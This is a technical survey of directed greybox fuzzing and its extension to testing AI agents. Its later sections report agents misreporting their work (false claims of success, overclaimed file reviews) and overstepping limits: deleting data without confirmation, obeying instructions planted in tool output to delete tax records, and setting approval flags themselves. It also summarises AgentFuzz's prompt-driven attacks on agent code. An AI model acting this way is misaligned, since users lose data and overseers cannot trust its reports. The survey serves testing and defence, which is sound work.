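The input "AFU" triggers the bug they have in mind. Its list has five locations: the second allocation, two function calls, the free and the write. UAFuzz counts how many of these a run reaches in order before it first departs from the list, and how many it reaches in any order:

| Input | Reached in order | Reached in any order |
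|---|---|---|
| "UUU" | 0 | 2 |
| "UFU" | 0 | 4 |
| "ABUA" | 2 | 3 |
| "AFAA" | 4 | 4 |
| "AFUA" | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the fuzzer already has "AAAA", "FFFF" and "UUUU" as seeds. AFL would discard "AFAA" because earlier inputs have already taken each of its branches. UAFuzz keeps it because no earlier input has followed the list as far. The count that ignores order only breaks ties, such as the one between "UUU" and "UFU".

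To set a seed's energy, UAFuzz adds one to the number of locations the seed reached in order, then multiplies the sum by two factors between 0 and 1. One factor is based on distance in the call graph, where calls that could lead from one event to the next count as shorter. The other is higher for seeds that take the right direction at branches between the listed locations. If both factors are the same for both seeds, "AFAA" gets five times the energy of "UFU".

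The score for "UFU" shows a drawback of this precision. In the program as Nguyen and colleagues print it, "UFU" frees the first piece of memory and then writes to it, which is also a use-after-free. It still scores 0 for order because it skips the second allocation. That score is reasonable for reproducing a recorded bug, but a tester who wants any use-after-free in the program would discard a real one.

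Use-after-free bugs also rarely crash the program, so a separate checker has to confirm them. Nguyen and colleagues use Valgrind, but it is too slow to run on every input, so they send it only those that reach the allocation, free and use in order. Valgrind is still needed because an input can reach all three locations without the events involving the same memory. On the small program, UAFuzz triggered the bug within 20 minutes and sent Valgrind one input, while AFLGo sent 120 and found nothing in two hours. On real bugs, UAFuzz was on average twice as fast as existing directed fuzzers and succeeded in 34% more runs.

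### The call stack as a target

*SDFuzz* (Li, Meng and Zhang, 2024) applies a similar idea to other types of bug. It defines a target state as the stack of active function calls when the bug occurs, including the line of each call. For a bug with several events, the target is an ordered list of such stacks. Reports for 191 of 259 past crashes in four programs included such a stack.

SDFuzz scores a run by the share of the target call stack it has matched, counted from the outermost call. Suppose the target consists of two stacks, one where memory is freed and one where it is used. A run that has completed the first and matched two of the four calls in the second scores (1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. SDFuzz ranks seeds by this score and uses graph distance to break ties.

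The stack also lets SDFuzz stop some runs that Beacon would let continue. In one example, `main` reads a number and calls either `option1` or `option2`, both of which call the function with the faulty line. The crash report shows that the program reached that line through `option1`. While the program is still reading the number, its stack doesn't match, but it can return and call `option1` later. Once it has gone through `option2`, no path leads back to the `option1` call, so SDFuzz can end the run. Beacon would let the run continue because it can still reach the faulty line.

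In the code Li and colleagues print, numbers from 10 to 20 make the same assertion fail on the route through `option2`, although they describe that route as reaching the line without triggering the failure. SDFuzz would end those runs too, so like UAFuzz it can miss a second way to trigger the same fault. This matters most in patch testing, where an incomplete fix may have blocked only the recorded route.

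SDFuzz stops collecting coverage in code that seems irrelevant to the target stack but lets the program run through it, so a missing edge in the graph does less damage than in SieveFuzz. It still relies on the graph being correct when it ends runs early.

SDFuzz triggered 44 of 45 known vulnerabilities, with five 24-hour runs for each. It was on average 2.83 times as fast as AFLGo, 1.81 times as fast as SieveFuzz and 1.29 times as fast as Beacon. These averages are geometric means, which are less distorted by a few extreme ratios than ordinary averages are. Li and colleagues compared SDFuzz only with directed fuzzers, so it isn't clear whether it would beat a good undirected one.

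### Milestones written by a language model

UAFuzz needs a recorded bug trace and SDFuzz needs a call stack, and neither contains much information about the data a run must have. Locus uses a language model to write conditions that a run must meet on the way to the canary. It inserts them into the program as ordinary `if` statements that end the run when a condition fails. Meeting a condition counts as new coverage, so the fuzzer keeps the input as a seed. Like Beacon's checks, the conditions also work with undirected fuzzers.

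One of the bugs is a buffer overflow in LibPNG's handling of colour palettes. A PNG file consists of chunks, and only a file with a palette chunk can trigger the bug. The library reads chunks in a loop with one branch for each type, and all these branches are equally far from the target in the graph. The agent in Locus, a language model with tools for searching the code, went through three versions of a condition:

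1. It required a palette just before the faulty function, where the library already had nearly the same check.
2. It moved the check to the end of the reading loop, so that runs without a palette would stop sooner.
3. It moved the check to the point where the library meets the image data. The PNG standard requires the palette to come before the data, so a file with no palette by then can't trigger the bug.

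The final version changed three lines and made AFLGo eight times as fast on this bug.

A wrong condition could make the bug impossible to find, as happened with some of Beacon's pruning. Locus therefore checks each proposed condition by compiling the program and then using a symbolic executor to search for a path that fails the condition but still satisfies the canary. If it finds one, the condition is too strict, and the agent tries again with that feedback. The search follows loops for only a limited number of rounds, so finding no such path is good evidence, but not proof, that the condition isn't too strict.

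Zhu and colleagues also tried Locus without this validation. AFL++ alone took 2,555 seconds to trigger one bug in a TIFF library. It took 33,931 seconds with unvalidated conditions and 682 with validated ones. The directed fuzzer SelectFuzz took 58,851 seconds alone and 7,833 with validated conditions, but it never triggered the bug with unvalidated ones.

The average speed-up reported for Locus, 41.6 times over eight fuzzers and 28 Magma bugs, gives too favourable an impression. For SelectFuzz the average is 214, but most of that comes from two bugs with ratios above 1,500, and the median calculated from the published times is about 2.9. For AFL++ the average is 15.3 and the median is about 2.1. The AFL++ result is still impressive, because AFL++ is a strong undirected fuzzer that triggered all 28 bugs without Locus, and Locus made it faster on every one.

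These times leave out preparation, which took between 8 and 23 minutes per program, depending on its size. On one bug in an audio library, Locus reduced AFL++'s time from 451 seconds to 19, but preparing that library took 498 seconds. Preparation is worthwhile for bugs that take hours to trigger, or when a tester fuzzes the same target repeatedly. The language model cost about $0.72 per bug. Zhu and colleagues also found nine new bugs with Locus. AFL++ without Locus triggered two of them within 24 hours, but that comparison favours Locus because it includes only bugs that Locus helped to find.

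*SEEDSMITH* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to write seeds. It addresses runs that reach a target without triggering it. In the image library OpenJPEG, for instance, one crash occurs only when six conditions on the position and size of image tiles are met. The directed fuzzer AFLRun reached the surrounding function but didn't meet all six conditions in 24 hours. It would have rated an input that met five of them no higher than one that met none.

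SeedSmith divides the work between two agents. The first starts from the target function and searches the code for a path to it, including indirect calls that static analysis misses. It also looks for the values that would cause a crash, then writes a report with a plan for the input. The second turns the report into Python scripts that generate files, which is easier than writing an image or PDF byte by byte. SeedSmith runs the program on these files and returns the results to the second agent, for up to ten rounds. If none of the files causes the crash, they all become seeds for an ordinary fuzzer.

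On one Magma bug in a PDF library, the fuzzers reached the target within seconds from the usual seeds but never triggered the bug in 24 hours. A seed from SeedSmith triggered it immediately. Across 23 Magma bugs, adding SeedSmith's seeds to the usual ones made AFL++ 11.51 times as fast, by geometric mean. For five of the bugs, a generated file caused the crash without any fuzzing, and SeedSmith's developers counted each of these as one second. On the 15 other bugs that AFL++ triggered with either set of seeds, the published times give a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Most of the benefit therefore came from working out the input in advance, much as a symbolic executor does, rather than from giving the fuzzer better starting points.

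### Rules over time

Some bugs have no canary because no single moment in the run is wrong. For example, a server that accepts a request but never answers it may be in a normal state each time the tester checks. To detect such a bug, the tester needs a rule about the whole run.

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, for example that the server never sends a file to a client who hasn't logged in. A run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, for example that the server answers every request. Only an infinite run can violate it, because after any finite number of steps the answer might still come.

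Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Linear-time Temporal Logic guided Greybox Fuzzing*, present LTL-Fuzzer, which searches for violations of both. It takes rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as F ("at some point from now on") and G ("at every point from now on") to "and", "or" and "not". Their example is the file server Pure-FTPd. When a client exceeds its storage quota, the server must stop receiving data and reply with code 552. A run breaks this rule if it satisfies

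```
F( a and F( o and G( not n ) ) )
```

Here `a` means the quota is switched on, `o` means the client's files exceed it, and `n` means the server sends the reply. In words, the quota is on, the client later exceeds it, and the server never sends the reply from then on.

LTL-Fuzzer converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads the run's events and moves between states:

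1. It starts in state 0 and waits for `a`.
2. On `a` it moves to state 1 and waits for `o`.
3. On `o` it can move to state 2, the accepting state, where it can remain only as long as `n` doesn't occur.

The automaton accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often, and an accepted run violates the property. The distance is the number of steps left to the accepting state, which is 2, 1 or 0. Reaching distance 0 ends the search for a safety property, but for a liveness property such as this one, the fuzzer must also show that the run can stay in that state forever.

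LTL-Fuzzer records the program's state, a hash of its registers and memory, at the start of each round of a loop, because even a loop that has run a thousand times may end on the next round. If the same state occurs twice without a reply in between, and the program always reacts to the same input in the same way, then repeating the input that led from one occurrence to the next will keep it in the loop forever. The check can miss an infinite loop if a clock stored in memory makes every state look new, and it can report a false one if the record leaves out a relevant variable. In Pure-FTPd, Meng and colleagues confirmed the loop by repeating the relevant part of the uploaded file. The server never set a file-size limit because the assignment was inside a condition that never held.

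A time limit avoids the problem. "The server answers within 30 seconds" is a safety property, because a run violates it as soon as 30 seconds pass without an answer. The fuzzer can therefore check it on any run. But if the limit is too short, slow but correct runs fail the test, and if it is too long, the fuzzer wastes time on every stuck run.

To move through the automaton, LTL-Fuzzer saves the shortest beginning of each input that made a given amount of progress. It chooses one of these prefixes by the score

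```
score = s / (s + r) + 1 / n
```

where s is the length of the state sequence so far, r the number of steps left and n the length of the prefix. It then looks up which event would bring the next step and where in the code that event occurs. That location becomes an AFLGo target, and the fuzzer keeps the prefix fixed while it mutates the rest. The automaton thus determines the order of the targets, and AFLGo's distance guides the search for each one.

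The score favours short prefixes, perhaps too strongly. If s counts states and n counts messages, a one-message prefix in state 1 scores 2/3 + 1 = 1.67, while a 20-message prefix that has reached state 2 scores 1 + 1/20 = 1.05.

Meng and colleagues tested LTL-Fuzzer on 14 known vulnerabilities in network software, with a rule for each. It found all 14, in 1.91 hours on average. Plain AFLGo found 5, and AFLGo with only the rule checker added found 12, so most of the difference came from having an oracle that recognises the violation. Guidance by the automaton added the last two, both infinite loops, and cut the average time for the other 12 from about 3.7 hours to about 1.7. Plain AFLGo missed Heartbleed, although Böhme and colleagues had triggered it with AFLGo in about 19 minutes, so the setups must have differed considerably.

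The tester has to write each rule and match its events to lines of code. This took one of the researchers 20 minutes for the quota rule. The researchers wrote 50 rules from the official descriptions of network protocols and found 15 new bugs with them.

### A file deleted before any backup

A smaller rule shows what the automaton distance measures. Suppose a clean-up program must never delete a file before a backup of it has succeeded. This is a safety property, and its automaton has three states:

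```
open  -- file deleted -->      violated
open  -- backup succeeds -->   safe
(any other event leaves the state unchanged)
```

Every run starts in "open", one step from a violation. From "safe" no path leads to "violated", so the distance there is infinite. Three runs give these results:

| Events | Final state | Steps to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| backup fails, program stops | open | 1 |
| backup fails, file deleted | violated | 0 |
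| backup succeeds, file deleted | safe | infinite |

A fuzzer could end the third run as soon as the backup succeeds, because that run can then no longer reach the target. But the first run's distance is no better than that of a run in which nothing has happened yet. The failed backup probably makes a violation more likely, but the automaton has no step for it. The distance measures only how many events are still missing, regardless of how likely they are.

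The tester can make the distance more informative by adding events that must come before the violation. Suppose the program always moves a file to a trash folder before permanently deleting it. If the tester adds a state for "in the trash, no backup", a run starts two steps from the violation and is one step away once it reaches that state.

A run might move the file to the trash, back it up successfully, and then delete it. This run ends in "safe", at infinite distance, although it was one step from a violation just before the backup. A fuzzer that checked only the final state would discard it. Saving the prefix that ends just before the backup, as LTL-Fuzzer does, lets the fuzzer try other continuations, including one in which the backup fails.

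## Irreversible actions and abandoned tasks as targets

The backup rule is easy to check because it mentions only two events, but it is a poor test for harm. A run breaks the rule if it deletes a file without a backup, even if a colleague has a copy, but not if it backs up the file and then emails it to the wrong person. To find harmful runs, a tester needs targets that describe the state a run leaves behind. Irreversible actions and abandoned tasks are two such targets, but a fuzzer can aim at them only if a program can decide whether a run ended in one.

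### A change that nobody can undo

An outcome is irreversible if nobody can restore an acceptable earlier state with the actions and budget available. Before a program can check this, the tester has to decide which states are acceptable, whose actions count and how large the budget is. For example, a state might be acceptable if every customer record matches a snapshot from before the run, ignoring timestamps. The tester might count only what the agent can do with its own tools, or also what an administrator can do. The budget can limit time and money as well as steps.

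The program can't try every sequence of actions, so the tester gives it a list of recovery procedures, such as restoring a backup. If one of them works, the change was reversible. If none does, the tester may still have forgotten one, so the check errs toward calling changes irreversible. Four cases show how the definition works:

| Change | Reversible if | Irreversible if |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted file with a backup | the backup is recent enough and somebody whose actions count can restore it | the backup lacks important edits, or the agent deleted it too |
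| Sent email | the mail system is still holding the message back | the message has arrived |
| Refundable payment | the refund arrives in time and any fee is within the budget | the refund period has ended |
| Overwritten code branch | a copy of the old commits survives somewhere | the lost work was never committed, or no copy is left |

If the snapshot covers only the sender's mailbox, deleting the email from the "Sent" folder looks like a full recovery, even though the recipient has read it. The file can become unrecoverable when its backup expires, and the payment can become irreversible when the refund period ends, even if the agent does nothing more.

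Some tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The tester therefore has to exempt the changes that the task requires, such as removing accounts that really are unused. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) separates destructive side effects from irreversible actions that an agent takes without confirmation. An agent can delete the right record and still fail to get confirmation first.

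Classifying tools is simpler than classifying runs. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, call a tool destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A program can apply these labels before any run starts, but they describe only what a tool could do. A shell tool is labelled destructive even in a run that uses it only to list files.

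### A run that stops short

A run abandons its task if it stops without reaching the goal and without a correct report that the goal is out of reach:

```
abandoned = the run has stopped
            and the goal is not reached
            and not (the agent reported the goal out of reach, and it was)
```

The trace shows whether the run has stopped, the end state usually shows whether the agent reached the goal, and the final message contains any report. Checking whether the report is correct is harder, because a program can't generally prove that a task is impossible. The tester can use tasks with a known solution and replay that solution under the same faults. If the solution still works, the goal was reachable. If a fault blocks it, for example by cutting off the only database, the agent may be right to give up, though another solution could exist.

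An agent is justified in refusing a task that its rules forbid, so the tester should treat forbidden goals as unreachable. For example, an agent that declines a refund because the airline's policy forbids it hasn't abandoned the task. If the policy allows the refund, declining it counts as abandonment, even if the agent admits that it did nothing.

If an agent asks the user a question and somebody can answer, the run is only paused. The test therefore needs a simulated user, and the run counts as stopped only if the agent gives up after the reply. Otherwise the tester would record a failure whenever an agent sensibly asked before deleting something.

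The clearest case of abandonment is a false claim of success, where the agent has not reached the goal but reports that it has. An agent that repeats a failing call until its budget runs out has also abandoned the task, even though it never decided to stop, because the user gets neither a result nor a warning. The tester should record these loops separately, since a larger budget might help a slow agent but not one that gives up.

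In the terms introduced with LTL-Fuzzer, an irreversible outcome violates a safety property, because once it happens, nothing later in the run can repair the damage. Abandonment violates a bounded liveness property, such as "within 200 steps, the agent reaches the goal or correctly reports that it can't". The agent can still satisfy this property until it stops or runs out of steps. A tester needs both targets, because an agent that never acts would cause no irreversible damage but would abandon every task.

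### Reversibility as a number

Formal measures of reversibility come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to penalise an agent for unnecessary damage. They start from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

```
R(x; y) = the highest expected value of g^N over all ways of acting
```

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, and g is a discount factor of at most 1. If g is 1, R is simply the best achievable probability of ever getting to y. Relative reachability compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

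```
penalty = average over all states s of  max( R(baseline; s) - R(current; s), 0 )
```

Suppose a folder contains files A and B, and the agent can delete files but not restore them. The folder has four possible states: both files, only A, only B, and neither. An agent that has done nothing can reach all four. After deleting B, it can reach only two, so with g = 1 the penalty is 0.5. Deleting both files leaves one reachable state, so the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure based only on the reachability of the baseline would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases.

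In a larger folder of this kind, k deletions give a penalty of 1 − 1/2^k. The first deletion adds 0.5, and the next thousand together add less than 0.5. Relative reachability therefore ranks larger losses as worse, but the penalty for losing ten files is almost the same as for losing an entire archive.

The choice of baseline matters too. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Similarly, a tester who compares the end state of an agent's run with its start would wrongly blame the agent for an account that another employee closed during the run. The tester can avoid this by running a second copy of the environment without the agent and comparing the two end states.

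Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and to follow both cases through later steps. This catches delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. A software agent could cause a similar delayed effect by scheduling a job that deletes files overnight.

In a small grid world where a box can get stuck in a corner, relative reachability led the agent to take the safe route with every baseline, while the simpler measure always failed. But Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation isn't feasible for anything much more complex. It needs the reachability between all pairs of states and a simulator for the baseline. Relative reachability also measures recovery only by the time it takes and gives every state the same weight, so a lost temporary file can count as much as a lost customer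 record.

Attainable utility is a related measure that replaces the states with a chosen set of reward functions. A tester could use it to list jobs, such as sending invoices, that must remain possible after a run. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) treats both measures as special cases of a general measure that adds up differences in value.

An agent can learn from experience which actions are hard to undo instead of computing reachability. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's K-step degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all ways of acting, of returning to the original state within K steps. Because this is hard to compute, they train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If observations with files present always come before those with files missing, deletion is probably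 irreversible, whereas if files come and go, both orders are about equally likely.

The estimate for an action is the probability that the original state appears after the new one, given that both occur in a run. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that its exact value is at least half the agent's probability of ever returning. A value near 0 therefore means that this particular agent hardly ever returns, but not that it couldn't. If no agent in the training runs ever opened the trash folder, a deletion that takes one click to undo would look permanent. They warn about this kind of overfitting, and their guarantee for all ways of acting assumes that the agent takes every possible action with a probability above some ρ:

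```
estimate >= (ρ^K / 2) * degree of reversibility within K steps
```

With ρ = 0.01 and K = 3, the estimate would have to fall below one in two million to prove that the agent can't reliably undo a deletion in three steps. A language-model agent can write an almost unlimited number of different tool calls, so ρ is practically zero and the guarantee is useless.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a related method that learns a quantity that rises when an agent makes a hard-to-reverse transition. Grinsztajn and colleagues object that the method learns from random behaviour, which may never reach the interesting parts of a task.

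*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) also criticises the ordering method for depending on the agent's behaviour. It instead counts how often the agent returns to the same state within K steps. This count is simpler, but it still measures what the agent does, not what it could do. It also requires exact repeats of a state, which are rare if every record has a timestamp. The agent undoes bad steps by going back to the previous state, which is easy in a simulator but impossible after an email has arrived.

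For real tools, a handwritten list is probably more useful than either kind of measure. *POLAR* (2026) describes a guardrail that blocks a tool call if there is no allowed way to undo it (an "admissible inverse path"). A tester could use these inverse paths as the list of recovery procedures. But somebody has to describe every new set of tools, and the method is meant for settings where actions usually have an inverse.

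### Checking what happened

The most direct oracle compares the end state with the state that the task requires. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses two benchmarks that work this way: tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and AppWorld, which contains tasks in personal apps. An agent's claim that it refunded $686 doesn't count if the database has no record of the refund. But this oracle misses anything outside the recorded state, and it can pass a run that reached the required state by forbidden means. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes on an earlier version of tau2-bench.

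An oracle can also search the log for a particular tool call. This takes little compute and is exact when a tool does only one thing, such as cancelling a reservation. It works less well for shell commands, which can delete a file in many different ways. The log also has to show whether the call succeeded.

A language model can judge runs that are too varied for fixed rules. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a security-testing tool whose judge reads the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, every tool call and its result, and the final reply. The judge needs this full record because an agent may say it refuses and still carry out the action. It decides whether the agent's observable actions caused the targeted harm. If they didn't, it classifies the run as refusing, evasive or clarifying.

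Ma and colleagues tested the judge on 200 traces that people had labelled without seeing its verdicts. The judge found 48 of the 50 harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 150. These counts follow from the published precision of 90.6% and recall of 96.0%, which give an F1 score of 93.2%. The next table compares these results with those for other automatic labels.

| What the label describes | Labelled by | Matches with people |
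|---|---|---|
| Whether a run caused the targeted harm (Ma and colleagues) | language model | 193 of 200 |
| Whether a tool is destructive (Yao and colleagues) | language models | 51 of 56 |
| Whether a failed run claimed success or admitted failure (Advani) | text patterns | 183 of 200 |
| The same | GPT-5 | 167 of 200 |

In all five mismatches over tools, the language models classified an action as destructive when people judged it reversible or harmless. This error is safer for a guardrail than the opposite one, but it would make a fuzzer waste time on harmless actions.

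Even the error rate in the ASEval study could be too high for a rare target. Suppose one run in 1,000 causes irreversible damage, and the judge wrongly flags 5 of every 150 other runs. The judge would then raise about 33 false alarms for every real case. The sample was stratified, so the exact rate may differ in practice, but a fuzzer that keeps whatever the judge flags could easily steer toward the judge's mistakes. A tester can reduce this risk by checking each flagged run against the end state or the log.

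Language models seem to be worse at judging whether an agent finished a task. Advani had five models judge agent runs from tau2-bench and measured how well their answers separated false claims of success from real successes. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages raised the judges' completion scores whether or not the agent had done the work. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

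The judges' best score on AppWorld, 0.54, is weak evidence against them. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, but compared false claims with honest failures, and the agent hadn't completed the task in either group. A perfect judge would have given the same answer every time and scored about 0.5.

The better result in ASEval may be partly due to its newer judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but the tasks also differ. A harmful action appears in the trace, whereas to detect an abandoned task the judge has to infer what is missing. For abandonment, a tester should therefore rely on the end state wherever possible.

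### How often agents do damage

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether agents take an irreversible action when they can't be sure which record the user means. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match. When the search showed only one but reported two matches, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs. When it listed both, they went ahead in 20%. The three newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, always looked up the second reservation and never went ahead.

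When the search tool returned only one match and gave no sign of another, the newest models did no better than the others. They acted in 93% to 100% of runs, as they would have if only one reservation existed. They had no way of knowing about the second reservation, so the fault is in the tool. The result is still important for fault-injection testing, because a tester who hides one record can make even a careful agent cancel the wrong flight.

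These rates count actions on a doubtful record, some of which would have been on the right record by luck. Zhao and colleagues measured actual errors in a retail benchmark by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned the added customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

Zhao and colleagues gave an undo tool to 13 earlier agents. Those that had previously held back acted more often with the tool, but it didn't make the agents more open about their doubts. Of the 12 that acted on a counted second record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. An action that could be undone may therefore become permanent because nobody knows that it needs undoing.

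Agents also follow destructive instructions planted in tool output. In a test by Yao and colleagues, a user asked the agent to delete an old draft, and the tool that listed the notes returned an extra instruction to delete some tax records. Four of the five low-cost models tested deleted the tax records, in 10 to 215 of 240 runs each and 479 of 960 runs overall. The fifth never did. On a server that required a confirmation flag, the models often set the flag themselves, even when the planted text didn't mention it. Yao and colleagues also examined 41 programs for running agents and found that 32 had no approval step by default.

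Agents can also take harmful irreversible actions without an attacker. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test run in which the instructions escalated from archiving particular items to mass deletion. Gemini 3 Flash deleted the items without asking for confirmation, then reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. Blocking irreversible calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again reduced this over-correction by about 72%.

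Single runs are a poor guide to such rates. ASEval ran each of its tests three times, and its agent-specific attacks succeeded at least once in 47.4% of cases but all three times in only 21.8%. If a fuzzer tries a set of faults once and no harm results, those faults may still be harmful.

### How often agents stop short

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) had coding agents write complete software libraries from 104 specifications without human help. It counted an early stop if the agent declared the work finished in fewer than 100 turns, and a non-finish if it never did so because it was waiting for the user or ran out of time. Qwen3-Thinking stopped early in 49.0% of tasks and failed to finish in 46.2%. GPT-5 failed to finish in 84.5%, usually because it asked whether to continue and got no reply. If a simulated user had replied, many of those runs might not have counted as abandoned.

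The turn limit also misses most of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early and failed to finish only 1.9% of tasks, yet only five of its libraries passed all the tests. For nearly all the others, the agent declared the work finished, which is a false claim of success if the goal is to pass every test. A short run can also be complete. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that coding agents often have a correct fix long before they stop, and that some then break it. A tester who checked only the end state of those runs would see a failure and miss that the agent had already reached the goal.

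In newer tests, agents still often stop too soon. In most incomplete runs of *BABA-Bench* (2026), which simulates long patient-advocacy cases, the agent stopped before it ran out of actions. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no work. Giving Gemini Flash a verified route through each case raised its strict pass rate from 29.8% to 91.5%, so the agents mostly stopped because they hadn't found a route. Removing the obstacles that the benchmark calls friction did not raise the pass rate, so adding faults may not lead to more abandoned tasks.

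False reports are also common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to read every file in a review but didn't in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs, they claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. Advani found false claims of success in 45% to 47% of failed airline and retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where a simulated user could check the result. Over all 9,876 runs, most of which succeeded, the rate was about 6%.

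Advani's honest failures would often count as abandoned too. They include every failed run in which the agent admitted that it couldn't do the task, handed it over or asked whether to proceed, even if the goal was within reach. On AppWorld, Advani also left out 3,120 runs that stopped midway without a report, which are abandoned tasks by the definition above.

An agent's decision to stop can also be checked. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) restarted agents from points where the work was incomplete but recoverable. With an ordinary controller, the agents stopped without justification in 40 of 66 runs. When they had to provide evidence that the task was complete, none of the 66 runs ended in an unjustified stop.

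## Guided searches already run on agents and language-model applications

At least four tools run guided searches on agents or other language-model applications, but their targets are simpler than irreversible damage or an abandoned task. AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer target dangerous operations in an agent's code. VeriGrey looks for planted instructions that an agent obeys, and STELLAR looks for unsafe or wrong answers. All four vary the text the model reads, either in the user's request or in a tool's output. None of them injects tool errors, delays or stale data.

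### A dangerous operation as the target

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) adapts directed greybox fuzzing to the ordinary code around a language model. Its tool, AgentFuzz, targets operations that run shell commands, execute text as code, query a database, fetch a web address or fill in a template. An agent is vulnerable if text from a user's prompt can reach such an operation without a proper check. Each operation has a fixed place in the code, so it can serve as a target, as line 10 did in the ten-line program.

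In one example, an agent has three tools: a web search, a document search, and a document search that also checks permissions. Only the permission-checking search is dangerous, because it executes part of its argument as Python code. To trigger that execution, a prompt has to make the model choose that tool and pass it an argument that meets a condition in the tool's code.

Flipping bits in the prompt would hardly ever achieve this, so AgentFuzz has a language model write the prompts. AgentFuzz traces the calls backward from the dangerous operation and collects the names of the functions and classes on the way. These names usually describe what a tool does, and the language model uses them to write a first prompt. AgentFuzz runs this prompt, adds it to the seeds, and then repeatedly picks the highest-scoring seed and changes it. It can reword the prompt to fit the intended tool better. If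 the run failed a condition in the code, a constraint solver instead computes a value that satisfies the condition, and AgentFuzz puts that value into the prompt, much as Katch does with the bytes of a file.

### Scoring a prompt by meaning and distance

AFLGo computes distance from a call graph, but the agent in the example has no fixed call from its main loop to the dangerous tool. It looks up the tool the model names and calls it through a shared `run` function. The graph therefore omits the most important step, the model's choice of tool. AgentFuzz treats a function missing from the graph as infinitely far away.

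Even a complete graph wouldn't be enough to judge how close a prompt is to reaching the dangerous operation. The plain document search and the web search would be equally far from that operation in the graph, because in both cases the model picked the wrong tool from the same list. But a prompt that led to the plain document search may need only a few more words about permissions, while one that led to the web search has to ask for something different.

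AgentFuzz therefore combines the distance with a semantic score, a number that a language model assigns to a run according to its meaning:

```
score = 0.5 * S + 0.5 * x^(-k) - P
P     = 0.2 * (times the seed was chosen)
      + 0.1 * (times its call chain was chosen)
```

S is the semantic score, from 0 to 10, which the language model assigns by comparing the function names in the trace with those on the call chain that leads to the operation. A full match gets 10, a closely related tool gets 8 or 9, and an unrelated one gets 0. The number x is the length of the shortest path from any function in the trace to the operation. Using the shortest path avoids AFLGo's problem with averages over irrelevant blocks. Liu and colleagues set k to 1, so the distance score is 1/x. The penalty P keeps the fuzzer from choosing the same prompt forever.

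Suppose S is 8 for a prompt that led to the plain document search and 2 for one that led to the web search. Neither trace has a path to the operation in the broken graph, so x is infinite and the distance score is 0 for both:

| Tool that the prompt led to | S | Distance score | Score at the start | Score after 15 choices of the first seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain document search | 8 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 − 3.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
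| Web search | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The semantic score lets the fuzzer work on the better seed 15 times before the other catches up, whereas the two would tie from the start on distance alone. Both seeds target the same call chain, so both lose 1.5 points.

If one of the mutations then leads to the right tool and the run stops two steps from the operation, the new seed has S = 10 and x = 2. Its score before the penalty is 5.25, of which distance contributes 0.25. When a run is at least one step away, distance can add at most 0.5, as much as one point of the semantic score adds, so it can do little more than break ties.

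### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agent applications, with GPT-4o as the model in both the agents and the fuzzer. The applications contained 828 dangerous operations, and the fuzzer had five minutes for each. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the applications, and Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. By the time of publication, 23 had CVE numbers. (One passage of the paper gives 27, but its list of vulnerabilities contains 23.)

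The AgentFuzz paper compares its tool with LLMSmith, which looks for the same kind of flaw by static analysis. LLMSmith found 10 of the 34 vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms. This result strongly supports testing agents by running them, but it doesn't show that directing the search helps, because the comparison includes no undirected fuzzer.

The paper's average time to exposure, 121.8 minutes, is the total time for all 828 operations divided by the 34 vulnerabilities, so it isn't comparable with the times for AFLGo and its successors. Each operation was limited to five minutes, so each successful search must have been far shorter than this average.

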